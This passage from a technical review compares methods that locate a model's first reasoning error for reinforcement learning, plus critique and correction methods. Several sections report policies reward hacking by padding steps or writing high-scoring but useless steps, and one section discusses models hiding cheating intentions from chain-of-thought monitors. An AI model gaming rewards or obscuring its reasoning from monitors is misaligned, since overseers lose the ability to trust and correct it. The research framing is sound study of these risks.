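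Suppose the correct rollout and the ones with errors at steps 6 and 3 all begin with the same two steps. GRPO pushes these steps up by 1.73 once and down by 0.58 twice, so a third of the upward push remains. With Cliff, 88% remains. With VPPO, the two failed rollouts also push these steps up, making the total push about 49% stronger than the correct rollout's alone.

If a failed rollout takes a different route from the correct ones, there may be no correct rollout to offset the negative advantage on its sound steps. *Save the Good Prefix* gives the example of finding the limit of (eˣ − cos x − x)/x² as x approaches 0. One rollout differentiates the top and bottom twice and gets the right answer, 1. Another uses power series, which is also a valid method, but adds the x² terms incorrectly in step 5 and gets 3/2. GRPO discourages the whole series approach. With a positive prefix advantage,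 training encourages the correct steps before the error and discourages the faulty addition, so later rollouts are more likely to finish the series solution correctly.

Cliff's abstract describes the advantages on correct prefixes as positive, but with λ = 0 they are −*b*, which is usually slightly negative. They are positive only if correct rollouts are short enough compared with failed ones. For example, if failed rollouts are correct for half their length, correct rollouts must on average be less than half as long as failed ones. In the museum group, any λ above about 0.07 would also make the prefix advantage positive.

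VPPO's prefix advantages can also be negative. With α = 0.5, this happens when more than half the rollouts are correct. An optional floor raises negative prefix advantages to zero. In the experiments, this floor raised an instruction-tuned model's average score from 44.0 to 44.8 but lowered the scores of two base models by 0.7 and 0.8 points. A base model has learned only to continue text, so its correct prefixes may be less worth protecting.

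### When every rollout fails

If all four rollouts fail, their rewards are equal and GRPO gets no training signal from them. This happens most on hard problems, where guidance would be most useful.

VPPO still learns from such a group. If the museum group's correct rollout had also gone wrong at step 1, the averages would be 0.25, 0.10, 0 and 0, so correct prefixes would get an advantage of about 0.41 and faulty suffixes about −0.09. If all four rollouts had gone wrong at step 1, there would be no correct prefix, and VPPO would learn nothing either.

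Cliff skips groups in which all the rollouts fail or all succeed, because its formula would divide by a standard deviation of zero. Skipping them also means a model doesn't have to judge them. Cliff therefore refines what the policy learns from problems it sometimes solves, but doesn't help with problems it never solves.

### What the experiments found

VPPO located the first error with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model that stayed fixed during training. The first step that scored below 0.8 counted as the first error. Running this model added about 10% to the time per training update.

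In 3,000 failed rollouts from early in training, the correct prefix averaged 34% of the steps, and 88% of the rollouts had at least one correct step. To test whether such prefixes were useful, the researchers gave the policy 32 attempts at each of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, then had it continue 32 times from the correct prefix of each failed attempt. On eight problems, all 32 original attempts failed but at least one continuation succeeded. But a problem with 32 failed attempts received up to 1,024 continuations, and extra attempts help even without a prefix. When a GRPO-trained version of the same model got 128 attempts instead of 32, the share of AIME problems it solved at least once rose from 38.3% to 49.9%.

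The researchers trained three models with each method and averaged their accuracy over eight sets of maths problems.

| Method | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-4B, non-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 33.7 | 36.6 | 42.9 |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | 34.0 | 37.0 | 43.3 |
| Average step score mixed into the reward | 31.8 | 35.2 | 39.8 |
| Share of correct steps folded into the reward (RTS) | 32.4 | 35.0 | 43.1 |
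| VPPO | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.8 |

VPPO scored highest with all three models. The fairest comparison is with GRPO without the standard deviation, since VPPO leaves it out too, and there VPPO leads by 1.0 to 1.5 points. For the 8B model, most of the lead comes from one competition, where accuracy rose from 6.7% to 12.9%.

The comparison with RTS is weak evidence on whether combining the marks into one reward works. RTS gives a failed rollout the reward 1 / (1 + exp(β*s* + γ)), where *s* is its share of correct steps. With the reported settings, β = −10 and γ = 20, this reward never exceeds 0.00005, so RTS is practically identical to GRPO whenever at least one rollout in a group is correct. It can differ only when the whole group fails, because dividing by the tiny standard deviation of the rewards then magnifies the tiny differences between them. RTS still scored 1.3 points below GRPO with the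 smaller base model. Either the groups that fail entirely matter a great deal, or chance alone can shift an average by more than a point, in which case VPPO's lead is also uncertain.

#### The same teacher with and without the location

Han and colleagues tested the location's value more directly. They trained two small models, with a larger model as the teacher. The teacher first solved each problem, and if its answer was right, it used its solution to judge the student's rollouts and mark the first error in each failed one. If its answer was wrong, training used GRPO instead. In the control, the same teacher gave only a verdict, and all the tokens in a rollout shared one advantage. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

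| Student | Teacher | Maths: verdicts only | Maths: Cliff | Coding: verdicts only | Coding: Cliff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Strongest model | 62.4 | 65.7 | 24.8 | 26.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | 61.2 | 64.6 | 25.5 | 26.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-27B | 62.0 | 63.7 | 24.8 | 25.6 |
| Phi-4-mini | Strongest model | 49.9 | 51.7 | 24.9 | 24.9 |
| Phi-4-mini | Qwen3-32B | 50.2 | 51.5 | 22.7 | 23.6 |
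| Phi-4-mini | Gemma3-27B | 49.9 | 50.9 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

Ordinary GRPO with an automatic check scored 61.7 and 24.2 with Qwen, and 49.8 and 21.7 with Phi. Cliff beat training on the teacher's verdicts alone by an average of 2.1 points in maths and 0.8 in coding. In one coding comparison, the verdicts alone produced the whole improvement over GRPO. The consistent direction of the differences is better evidence than any single difference, and suggests that the error's location adds something a verdict from the same judge doesn't provide.

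Much expert work has no answer key to check the teacher's solution against, and without one the quality of the locator matters much more. When Han and colleagues removed that check, maths scores fell by less than a point with the strongest teacher and by 1.4 to 2.6 points with the weaker ones. Without the check, Phi trained with Gemma scored 48.3, below ordinary GRPO.

### Why marks can save so many attempts

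*Save the Good Prefix* proves that first-error marks can greatly reduce the number of attempts a policy needs. The theorem describes a reasoning tree with two options at each of *H* steps and a single path to the right answer. The policy starts by choosing at random and updates after every attempt.

If only a complete success earns a reward, the policy learns nothing until it happens to choose correctly *H* times in a row. That takes 2ᴴ attempts on average. The paper shows that the total number of attempts must be at least on the order of

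2ᴴ / (η*H*),

where η is the learning rate.

With marks, about half of the first attempts get step 1 right, and each of them makes that choice more likely next time. Once the policy reliably gets step 1 right, about half of its attempts also get step 2 right, and so on down the tree. To reach a success rate of 1 − ε, the policy needs at most on the order of

(*H* / (ηα)) · log(*H* / ε)

attempts. Apart from the logarithm, this grows in proportion to the number of steps.

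Xu and colleagues found a similar gap for hidden sequences. The tree theorem shows that an ordinary policy update can exploit this gap, as long as the policy makes new attempts as it improves.

The proof also assumes that the locator never makes mistakes, and it counts a prefix as correct only if it can still lead to the answer. A real locator may mark a true but useless step as correct. In one of the agent studies, a policy could earn reward this way by searching without ever answering. A model that already solves a problem fairly often has less to gain, so the theorem is most relevant to problems on which every rollout fails.

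### Earning credit without solving more problems

In the theorem, the number of steps is fixed, but a language model can choose how many to write. When VPPO rewarded the whole correct prefix, the policy began splitting its work into many small steps. In the museum solution, where step 6 calculates lunch for 24 people, the policy could first write "Lunch costs $4 per person" as one step and "Next, find the cost of all the lunches" as another. Both steps are correct and come before the error, so both earn credit even though the answer is still wrong. In one of the paper's examples, the policy used 26 steps for an algebra problem that it otherwise solved in four.

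VPPO counters this by giving no credit for the last part of the correct prefix, where small steps added just before an error tend to fall. The best cut tested was as long as the question. It reduced the number of steps and raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base from 34.4 to 35.4. But a question's length has no connection to how much a policy might pad its answer, and the researchers don't expect this cut to be best everywhere.

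The size of the credit matters too. With α between 0.3 and 0.7, VPPO's average stayed at about 35.4, but at 0.9 it fell to 33.0, below GRPO. Han and colleagues found a similar limit for Cliff with Qwen3-4B and the strongest teacher.

| λ | Average maths accuracy | Average response length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.7% | 1,506 |
| 0.5 | 64.7% | 1,481 |
| 1 | 64.0% | 1,959 |

With λ = 1, each token in a correct prefix gets the same advantage as a token in a correct rollout. A failed rollout can therefore get a larger total advantage than a correct one if its correct prefix is long enough. Han and colleagues show that this can't happen if λ is smaller than the typical length of a correct response divided by the maximum length, about 0.3 in their training. They also treat any response that reaches the maximum length as wrong from its first token. Otherwise the policy could get credit for generating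 correct statements until it reached the limit.

Using the reward model's scores directly makes the reward even easier for the policy to exploit. The mixed reward in the VPPO comparison was 0.8 times the average step score plus 0.2 for a right answer. A failed solution whose steps average 0.9 gets 0.72, while a correct one whose steps average 0.6 gets 0.68. The policy can therefore raise its reward by writing steps that score highly, whether or not they help solve the problem. This method did worse than GRPO with all three models. A cut-off at 0.8 reduces the incentive, because raising a step's score from 0.85 to 0.99 no longer increases the reward, but the policy can still learn to make errors that score above the cut-off.

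### A mark two steps late

Suppose the locator overlooks the missing lunches at step 6 and marks step 8 instead. The prefix treated as correct grows from five steps to seven, so steps 6 and 7 also get the prefix advantage.

| Method | Advantage of step 6, mark at step 6 | Advantage of step 6, mark at step 8 |
|---|---|---|
| VPPO, α = 0.5 | −0.34 | 0.14 |
| Cliff, λ = 0 | −0.68 | −0.13 |

VPPO now makes the policy *more* likely to leave out the teachers' lunches, while Cliff still discourages the mistake, but only about a fifth as strongly. Cliff has this advantage because it gives correct prefixes a small negative number.

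If the locator marks step 4, two steps early, VPPO gives the correct steps 4 and 5 an advantage of −0.31 instead of 0.16. *Save the Good Prefix* calls early marks benign because no faulty step receives credit. Early marks still discourage correct steps, but GRPO would have discouraged those steps too.

VPPO therefore uses a strict cut-off. On failed solutions from ProcessBench, a cut-off of 0.5 put 14.6% of marks too late and 11.2% too early. Raising it to 0.8 cut the late marks to 7.3% but increased the early ones to 25.0%. Exact matches rose only slightly, from 61.3% to 63.2%. In the remaining cases, the locator found no error and VPPO gave no prefix credit.

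VPPO's shortened prefix also protects against late marks. If the question is as long as two steps of the solution, the cut removes the last two steps before the mark. With a mark at step 8, only steps 1 to 5 would then earn credit, and all of them are correct. Cliff has no such margin, and its teacher judges each solution against a correct reference. In the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues, giving models the right answer made late marks more common.

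#### When a rollout repairs its own error

Suppose a rollout leaves out the lunches at step 6, adds them at step 8 and then divides by 27 instead of 24 at step 10. If the locator marks step 6, both methods treat the repair at step 8 exactly like the mistake it fixed. GRPO would also discourage the repair, because the rollout failed, but a better use of the error's location would encourage it.

Cliff's instructions tell the teacher not to flag a failed attempt that the student later corrects, so the teacher should mark step 10. The repair then gets the milder prefix advantage, as it should, but so does the slip at step 6. A single boundary can't separate the two steps because both come before the final error, so training needs a second label for the repair.

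### Spreading blame across an agent's run

Agents often make several errors in a run and recover from some of them, which makes this problem worse. Two methods from October 2026 therefore penalize individual steps instead of dividing the run at one point.

In *My FAULT*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) have the policy diagnose its own finished runs. For each error, the policy gives the type and the step and copies a quote from that step. A program discards any error whose quote doesn't match the step. The policy first learned the format from diagnoses that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote.

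Each type of error has a weight based on how strongly it is associated with failure when the policy attempts the same task several times. The type most strongly associated with failure has a weight of 1, and types that aren't associated with it have a weight of 0. If a ten-step run has an error with weight 1 at step 3 and another with weight 0.5 at step 7, its score is (1 + 0.5) / 10 = 0.15. With a penalty strength of 0.4, the run loses 0.06 in total, 0.04 of it at step 3 and 0.02 at step 7. Because the weights measure association, a harmless habit that is common in failing runs could also get a high weight.

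Because penalties differ between runs with the same outcome, FAULT can learn from groups in which every run fails or every run succeeds. On household tasks in the text game ALFWorld, 95% of groups gave it a usable signal, compared with 41% for GRPO. Qwen3-4B completed 91.0% of unseen tasks after training with FAULT and 71.6% after training with GRPO from the same starting point. But on search questions that took at most four steps, FAULT scored 43.8 and GRPO 45.7. Locating errors seems to help less when runs are so short that the outcome already narrows down where the error is.

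FAULT's diagnoses are often wrong about where the main error is. Before reinforcement learning, the policy placed it within two steps of the teacher's choice in 48% of cases, below Zhu and colleagues' target of 60%. In 82 of 300 failed training runs, the most heavily penalised step was the one that another model judged decisive. Success rates improved anyway, so imperfect locations can still help, but it is unclear how much of the gain comes from them because the ablated versions differ from FAULT in several ways at once.

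Having experts mark every training run would be impractical. The ALFWorld training has 160 updates, each with 16 tasks and eight runs per task, for a total of 20,480 runs. Marking them all would take over 9,000 hours at the Who&When annotators' rate of 27 minutes per run.

#### What the agent could have known

Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Of Errors and Echoes*, assign blame based on what the agent could see when it acted. In their example, a user wants item A and will pay only with a gift card.

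| Step | Action | Label | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent selects item B | New error | Penalty |
| 2 | It checks the stock of item B | Inherited consequence | No extra penalty |
| 3 | It keeps item B after the page shows the mismatch | Missed correction | Penalty |
| 4 | It switches to item A | Successful correction | Limited credit |
| 5 | It pays by credit card | New error | Penalty |

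The method, ECHO, uses a fixed model as a judge. The judge first reads the whole run to find possible errors and their effects. It then judges up to eight selected actions again, seeing only what the agent could see before each one. In the chair order, the judge would not blame the agent for copying the outdated address at step 2, but it could still blame the agent for using that address after reading the new one.

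Steps 1 and 3 split the penalty for the harm from the wrong item, so training doesn't count that harm twice. Suppose the item and the payment method each carry half the weight. Because the wrong item is a reversible harm, ECHO counts it at half its weight, or 0.25, and steps 1 and 3 get 0.125 each. Each step also gets a direct penalty for its own decision.

The credit for step 4 can't exceed a fixed fraction of step 1's penalty. Without that limit, an agent could gain reward by making a mistake and then fixing it. Diao and colleagues show that a fraction of two thirds or less removes this incentive, provided the judge assigns the blame correctly and one update can change a token's probability by at most 20%, a common limit. At two thirds, a penalty of 0.09 for step 1 limits the credit for step 4 to 0.06.

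ECHO's experiments also tested penalising only the first error. On τ²-Bench, a customer-service benchmark, an eight-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 6.7 points higher than one trained on the final reward alone. The full method added another 2.8 points, so penalising the first error alone gave about 70% of the improvement. Penalising every identified error did worse overall than penalising only the first. These results come from one benchmark with a model as the judge, but they suggest that a single mark can capture most of the benefit even when an agent makes several errors.

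FAULT learns from outcomes how harmful each type of error is, and its diagnoser is told how the run ended. ECHO sets penalty sizes by fixed rules and assigns blame without hindsight. The two papers trained on different tasks, so we can't tell from their scores which approach works better. An expert could provide ECHO's labels more easily than FAULT's estimates of harm, since a person can judge whether the agent had seen a problem but would struggle to estimate how much the problem lowered the chance of success.

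### Whether to reward the reasoning itself

When the steps are a model's reasoning, these methods train the model to reason in ways the locator approves of. Lightman and colleagues saw rewarding reasoning that people endorse as a safety benefit of process supervision, since outcome supervision rewards any reasoning that leads to the right result.

The opposing argument is that developers need honest reasoning to notice misbehaviour. Many models write a private chain of thought before they answer, and a monitor can read it for signs that the model plans to cheat. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) penalised a coding agent when a monitor found such plans. With enough of this training, the agent still cheated, but its reasoning no longer revealed that it intended to.

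First-error marks target mistakes instead of bad intentions, but they could create a similar pressure. Cliff instructs the teacher to treat a step as correct when unsure. A vague sentence is hard to prove wrong, so a policy could postpone the mark by writing less specific reasoning. Neither VPPO nor Cliff tested whether the trained models became harder to monitor.

In September 2026, OpenAI issued a statement on keeping graders from seeing the chain of thought. A grader that can't see the reasoning can't directly reward particular wording in it. Some indirect pressure remains, because GRPO applies the same advantage to all the tokens in a rollout, including any private reasoning that training covers.

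Lightman and colleagues' argument and the warning about monitoring are easier to reconcile if training separates private reasoning from submitted work. Submitted work includes proofs, messages to customers and commands that change a database. People have to rely on it, so it makes sense to reward correct steps and penalise faulty ones. A private draft is more useful to a monitor if the model has no reason to make it look good. The distinction doesn't exist in VPPO's experiments, where the numbered steps are both the reasoning and the answer.

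Cliff's coding instructions deliberately go beyond this limit. If a faulty line of code carries out a decision that the student explained earlier, the teacher must mark the explanation instead of the code. This shows more accurately where the error began. A team that wants to keep private reasoning informative would have to accept a later mark, on the first faulty line of code.

An expert would then see only the proof or the agent's actions and mark the first error. Training could apply different advantages to the submitted work before and after that mark, and apply only the outcome-based advantage to the private reasoning. A separate monitor could still read the private reasoning, as long as its findings don't affect the reward.

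## Written critiques and corrections of the faulty step

A mark at step 6 shows where the museum solution goes wrong, but not what is wrong with the step or what should replace it. An expert who has just found the error usually knows both. Writing them down takes extra time, and others can rely on the written explanation and correction only if they can check them.

### What a critique adds to a location

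Step 6 calculates lunch for 24 people. A good critique of it might read:

> Step 6 leaves people out. In the problem, everyone gets lunch, "teachers included", and step 1 counts 27 people. Step 6 should be "Lunch costs 27 × $4 = $108."

Besides the location, this gives the kind of error (an omission), the reason (the teachers eat too), the evidence (the quoted words and step 1) and a replacement step. A bad critique might read:

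> The lunch calculation is careless and makes the total wrong. The shops' gifts in step 8 look wrong too. The solver should recheck all the costs.

Nobody can check whether a calculation is "careless". The complaint about step 8 is false, since three gifts at $6 each do cost $18. The advice to recheck the costs would apply to any problem with prices.

| Claim in the good critique | How another expert can check it |
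|---|---|
| The teachers get lunch | Find the quoted words in the problem |
| There are 27 people | Look at step 1 |
| Lunch costs $108 | Multiply 27 by $4 |
| The replacement works | See whether it follows from steps 1–5 and leads to $15.00 |
| Step 6 is the *first* error | Read steps 1–5 |

The first three checks take seconds and are enough to confirm that step 6 is wrong. Only the last requires judging all the earlier steps. A good critique therefore helps a reviewer catch false alarms quickly, but it doesn't make it easier to find earlier errors that the expert missed.

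### Critiques as an aid to human reviewers

In early experiments, a model wrote the critiques and people decided whether to accept them. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a language model on human-written critiques of short summaries. They then asked labellers to find as many faults as possible in new summaries. Some labellers worked alone, and others saw up to eight critiques from the model. People had written some of the summaries to be misleading, with a flaw meant to be hard to detect.

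Labellers found the intended flaw 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without it (each with a standard error of about 5 points). The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of the assisted critiques valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones. Assisted labellers wrote more critiques, so the number of valid critiques per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96. These figures imply that the number of invalid critiques per summary also rose, from about 0.2 to 0.4.

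The model's critiques hardly changed how long labellers took. Labellers edited only 15% of the critiques they used, which may partly reflect anchoring on the suggestions. But they also found more of the intended flaws, which anchoring on false suggestions can't explain because those flaws were real.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code. The researchers used these ratings to train CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4 that attaches each comment to a quoted piece of the code.

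CriticGPT caught substantially more inserted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique. For bugs that ChatGPT had made on its own, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to a person's 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues think the human reviewers did worse mainly because they wrote fewer comments, and partly because they sometimes didn't know the code library.

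CriticGPT also invented more bugs than people did. Across the project, critics that made more claims caught more real bugs and raised more false alarms. The researchers could shift this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and adding a bonus for each comment when choosing among them. They didn't know which balance would produce the best training data. When reviewers edited CriticGPT's critiques, the results contained fewer invented bugs than the originals and covered more of the serious problems than critiques people wrote alone.

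The researchers also ran CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that one person had already rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, reviewers who saw its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, a second reviewer gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The difference doesn't cleanly measure how much the critiques helped, because CriticGPT had also picked which answers to review.

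Critiques didn't significantly help contractors judge harder code. The contractors saw two solutions to a difficult competition problem, one of which passed the tests, and had 20 minutes to choose the right one without running any code. McAleese and colleagues suspect the critic failed because they generated very many solutions to find suitable pairs but only one critique for each solution. So the evidence that critiques help is weakest on the problems where even qualified reviewers need help.

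### Why a critic needs a penalty for false alarms

Suppose a critic earns one point for each real fault it names and loses *c* points for each invented one. If a suspected fault is real with probability *p*, naming it earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*)*c*,

which is positive when *p* is greater than *c* / (1 + *c*). With *c* = 1, the critic should name only faults that are more likely real than not. With *c* = 0, it should name every fault it can think of, and the best critique of the museum solution would object to all ten steps.

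Rewarding the verdict alone doesn't solve this, because a critic can reject a faulty proof for an invented reason. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao et al., 2025) addresses this problem in a system that writes and checks proofs. The system's verifier model lists the problems in a proof and then scores it 0, ½ or 1. At first, training rewarded the verifier for how close its score came to a human expert's. If it had scored the museum solution 0 but blamed step 8, it would have received the full reward.

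Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the *meta-verifier*, to judge whether the reported problems exist and whether they justify the score. Training multiplies the reward for a correct score by the reward from the meta-verifier, so a correct score receives little reward if the problems behind it are invented. The meta-verifier needs its own training data, and Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *InT* that this requires supervision from people or a larger model. But checking a reported problem is easier for an expert than finding the first error, because it requires less reading.

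CriticGPT's inserted bugs similarly give raters a known fault to look for. Raters agreed more often on whether a critique mentioned that fault than on whether it contained trivial complaints. In automated evaluations, critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse. But people insert different bugs from the ones models make, and CriticGPT learned not to report many kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs.

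### From a critique to a training update

A team can use a located error for training in at least five ways. The table shows how each applies to the museum solution. The last one uses a version in which the solver later noticed the missing lunches and reached the right answer.

| Method | Steps 1–5 | Step 6 as written | New or later text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalise the quoted words | No change | Less likely | None |
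| Pair the step with a correction | Context only | Less likely | The corrected step becomes more likely |
| Train on a one-step correction | More likely | Left out | The corrected step becomes more likely |
| Restart before the error | Context only | Left out | New continuations become more or less likely, depending on their results |
| Mask the faulty text | More likely | Context only | The repair and later sound steps become more likely |

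#### Penalising the quoted words

If a critique quotes the faulty words, a program can find them in the trajectory and give only those tokens a negative advantage. With a penalty strength *c*, the loss is

*c* × [sum of log π(token | everything before it) over the quoted tokens],

where π is the policy's probability. Training lowers the loss by making those tokens less likely. Log probabilities have no lower limit, so training also needs a cap on how far it can push them down.

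In step 6, the penalty could apply only to the number 24, not to the correct price beside it. FAULT, which has a policy diagnose its own runs, also requires an exact quote but penalises the whole step. Yang, Bai and colleagues object that penalising a wrong step doesn't ensure a better one replaces it. If 24 becomes less likely, the policy might write 25 or 3 instead of 27.

#### Pairing the faulty step with a corrected one

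Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024) avoid this in *Step-DPO* by comparing two versions of the same step. The input is a problem, a correct prefix, the faulty next step *l* and a correct next step *w*. The loss is

−log σ(β × [log(π(*w*) / π₀(*w*)) − log(π(*l*) / π₀(*l*))]).

Here π₀ is a frozen copy of the policy from before training, β is a constant, σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), and all the probabilities are conditional on the same prefix. At the start the two policies are identical and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the corrected lunch step and halves that of the faulty one, the loss falls to 0.41 with β = 0.5. The loss depends only on how much the probability of the corrected step has changed relative to that of the faulty one, so it can also fall when both steps become less likely, as long as the faulty one's probability drops by a larger factor.

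GPT-4 or a person located the first error, and the model being trained wrote the corrected step by trying again from the correct steps before it. Training on about 10,000 pairs of faulty and corrected steps raised the MATH benchmark scores of models with over 70 billion parameters by nearly three points.

In *ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025), human annotators judged each step of an agent that used tools such as a search engine and a calculator. When a step was wrong, they rewrote it, and the agent continued from the corrected version. Every new step followed a prefix that the annotators had approved or corrected, so they could find several independent errors in one task without deciding which ones followed from the first. Nath and colleagues used the 485 tasks mainly to test other models. The best of these, o1-preview, chose the human correction over the faulty original 80% of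 the time. A language model labelled and rewrote the steps in the data used to train their reward models.

#### Training on a one-step correction

In January 2026, *InT* introduced intervention training, in which a model corrects its own failed solutions. The model compares its attempt with a reference solution, names the first wrong step and writes a replacement for that step only. The researchers discard any replacement that contains the final answer. They then train the model to imitate the correct prefix and the replacement. If the error is at step *k*, the loss is

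−log π(steps 1 to *k* − 1) − log π(new step *k* | steps 1 to *k* − 1).

Yang, Bai and colleagues tested whether the corrections helped before training on them. They took 334 competition problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed 128 times each and sampled 32 continuations from several starting points.

| Starting point | Correct continuations | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 0.098% | 40 |
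| Correct prefix | 0.073% | 31 |
| Correct prefix and the original faulty step | 0.071% | 29 |
| Correct prefix and a replacement written without the reference solution | 0.171% | 47 |
| Correct prefix and a replacement written with the reference solution | 1.56% | 80 |

Returning to the correct prefix didn't help at all, so knowing where the error was wasn't enough. The improvement came from the replacement step, and most of that step's value came from the reference solution. The test in which 30 coding agents succeeded after a human correction didn't include a comparison with restarting without one. On these problems, such restarts almost always failed, so the extra attempt doesn't explain the improvement. Even with the best replacements, more than 98% of continuations still failed.

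The text a model is trained to imitate strongly affects how many problems it can solve. A model trained on prefixes and replacements solved 202 of 235 test problems at least once. Without the prefixes it solved 162, probably because it began its solutions differently and the replacements no longer fitted. When training also included the successful continuation after each replacement, the number fell to 111. The researchers had expected such continuations to narrow the range of solutions the model tries.

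The main experiment used only replacements from which at least one of 32 continuations succeeded, which left 1,076 problems. Training on these replacements and then applying ordinary reinforcement learning raised accuracy on 40 Olympiad-level problems from 11.7% to 25.6%. Reinforcement learning alone reached 23.5%, so the corrections account for only about 2 of the 14 points. The paper's reported average also includes the training problems. On the four test sets alone, the average is 25.1 for the original model, 32.0 with reinforcement learning and 34.9 with the corrections as well.

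#### Restarting before the error

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, need no written correction. In Self-Reset Policy Optimization, published in May, the policy reads one of its own failed solutions and names the first wrong step, without a reference solution. It then writes four new continuations from just before that step, and an automatic check scores their results. If *Â* is a continuation's advantage relative to the other three and *T* is its length in tokens, the loss is the average over the four of

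−(*Â* / *T*) × [sum of log π(token | prefix and earlier new tokens)].

If three of the four continuations of the museum solution include the teachers and one omits them again, the three each get an advantage of 0.58 and the other gets −1.73. The five shared steps get no update, so there is no need to choose between a positive and a negative advantage for them. Half the training attempts still start from the beginning of the problem.

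The method had the best score on seven of ten benchmarks with a 14-billion-parameter model and on six with a seven-billion-parameter one. Although both models trained on Olympiad problems, the method helped least on held-out problems of that kind, where the larger model scored 26.0% before training and 25.5% after. The gains came on other subjects, and locating the faulty step wasn't always the reason for them. In physics, the larger model scored 26.9% with GRPO, 39.8% when it restarted from random steps and 45.5% when it restarted from located ones. The smaller model scored 42.3%, 33.9% and 54.5%. Results varied widely between the three training runs, so the size of these differences is uncertain.

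Samanta and colleagues also compared where the policy and Claude Opus 4.5 located the error in coding problems. About half of the policy's locations were too late, so the new continuations started from a prefix that already contained the error. At least one of the four continuations succeeded in 16.3% of these cases, compared with 28.7% when the prefix was error-free. A more accurate locator would probably help, although the error-free prefixes may also have come from easier problems.

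A theoretical analysis gives a reason to restart from well-chosen steps. Call a position improvable if some other next step would do clearly better than what the policy usually writes, and let *p* be the share of such positions. If an infallible locator picks them out, each update needs a fraction *p*² of the samples that random restarts need, and the guaranteed improvement is 1 / (2*p*) times as large. With *p* = 0.1, that means a hundredth of the samples and five times the improvement. But finding one improvable position by asking about positions at random would then take about ten questions, and the analysis assumes these take little effort. If a human expert had to answer them, they could be the largest part of the work.

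#### Masking the faulty text

The methods above start from a failed solution, or from a faulty step in one. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *ROSS*, instead use attempts that succeeded despite mistakes or detours. The attempts come from earlier stages of a model's training. Another model, GLM-5.2, reads each one and selects the parts worth learning. Let *m* be 1 for a selected token and 0 for any other. The loss is

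−[sum of *m* × log π(token | everything before it)] / [sum of *m*].

The masked mistakes stay in the text that the model reads, but it doesn't learn to write them. In one example, an earlier attempt first gives a count of 1,024 possibilities, then corrects it to 1,007 to account for an overlooked condition. The faulty count is masked, but the model can still learn to make the correction.

Training Qwen3.6-35B-A3B this way raised its average on six benchmarks from 58.4% to 62.2%. Training on the same attempts without the mask gave an average of 58.5%, so nearly all of the gain came from the masking. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, the score rose from 64.2% to 68.4%, compared with 65.2% from imitating all the successful runs in full. The mask covered about a tenth of the text in mathematics and a quarter in code. In mathematics, most of the masked text was mistakes the model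 later corrected, but in code it was mostly redundant exploration, which an expert looking for the first error wouldn't mark.

### What the extra writing costs

The available times combine reading and writing. The 50 minutes that CriticGPT's human reviewers spent on a critique include understanding the code and looking for bugs, and the 27 minutes per run for Who&When include writing a reason for each label. To measure how much time writing adds, a study would have to time experts who only mark the error and others who also explain or correct it.

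Writing the critique probably takes up a small part of the expert's time. Human critiques in CriticGPT's training data averaged 126 tokens, or around 95 words, which would take about three minutes to write at 30 words a minute. Finding the error takes longer, especially in long solutions. Yang, Bai and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro locate the first error in failed solutions, and over 60% of these errors came after the 50th step (over 70% according to another part of the paper). An expert who spends 30 seconds on each step would read for at least 25 minutes before reaching such an error.

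Writing a replacement step can take far longer than writing an explanation. Replacing 24 with 27 takes no thought, but repairing a false lemma may require the expert to prove a different one. Suppose a bare mark takes 27 minutes. If a correction adds 5 minutes, the expert gets through 16% fewer trajectories in the same time, so each corrected mark has to be at least 1.19 times as useful as a bare one. If the correction adds 27 minutes, the corrected mark has to be at least twice as useful.

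How much a written correction adds depends on what the policy can do by itself. In the idealised search for a hidden ten-step sequence, corrections cut the attempts needed from about fifty to about ten. On the hardest problems in *InT*, giving only the error's location did not raise the success rate, but giving a correction raised it about twentyfold. A model wrote those corrections, though, and nobody has measured how much more an expert's would add. In the coding experiment with restarts, the policy often found a good continuation once it had a clean prefix, so a written correction would have added less.

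Before asking an expert to write a correction, a team can check whether the policy can produce one itself. After the expert marks the first error, the policy tries several continuations from the steps before it. If one succeeds, it supplies the corrected step without taking more of the expert's time. The team asks for a written correction only if they all fail. This method requires an automatic way to check results. In open-ended work, the expert would have to judge the continuations too, which could take longer than writing the correction.

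### When a correction misleads

A faulty step can have several valid repairs. Another expert might keep the $96 as the cost of the pupils' lunches and add a line for the teachers: 3 × $4 = $12. Both repairs lead to $15.00. A team that scores a model by whether it reproduces the first expert's correction will reject the second expert's. Training on a single correction also makes that wording more likely at the expense of others that are just as good. This is a bigger concern for agents, which can often get the same fact in several ways. Nath and colleagues chose tools with overlapping uses so that tasks would have more than one valid route. Restarting has an advantage here because it rewards any continuation that works.

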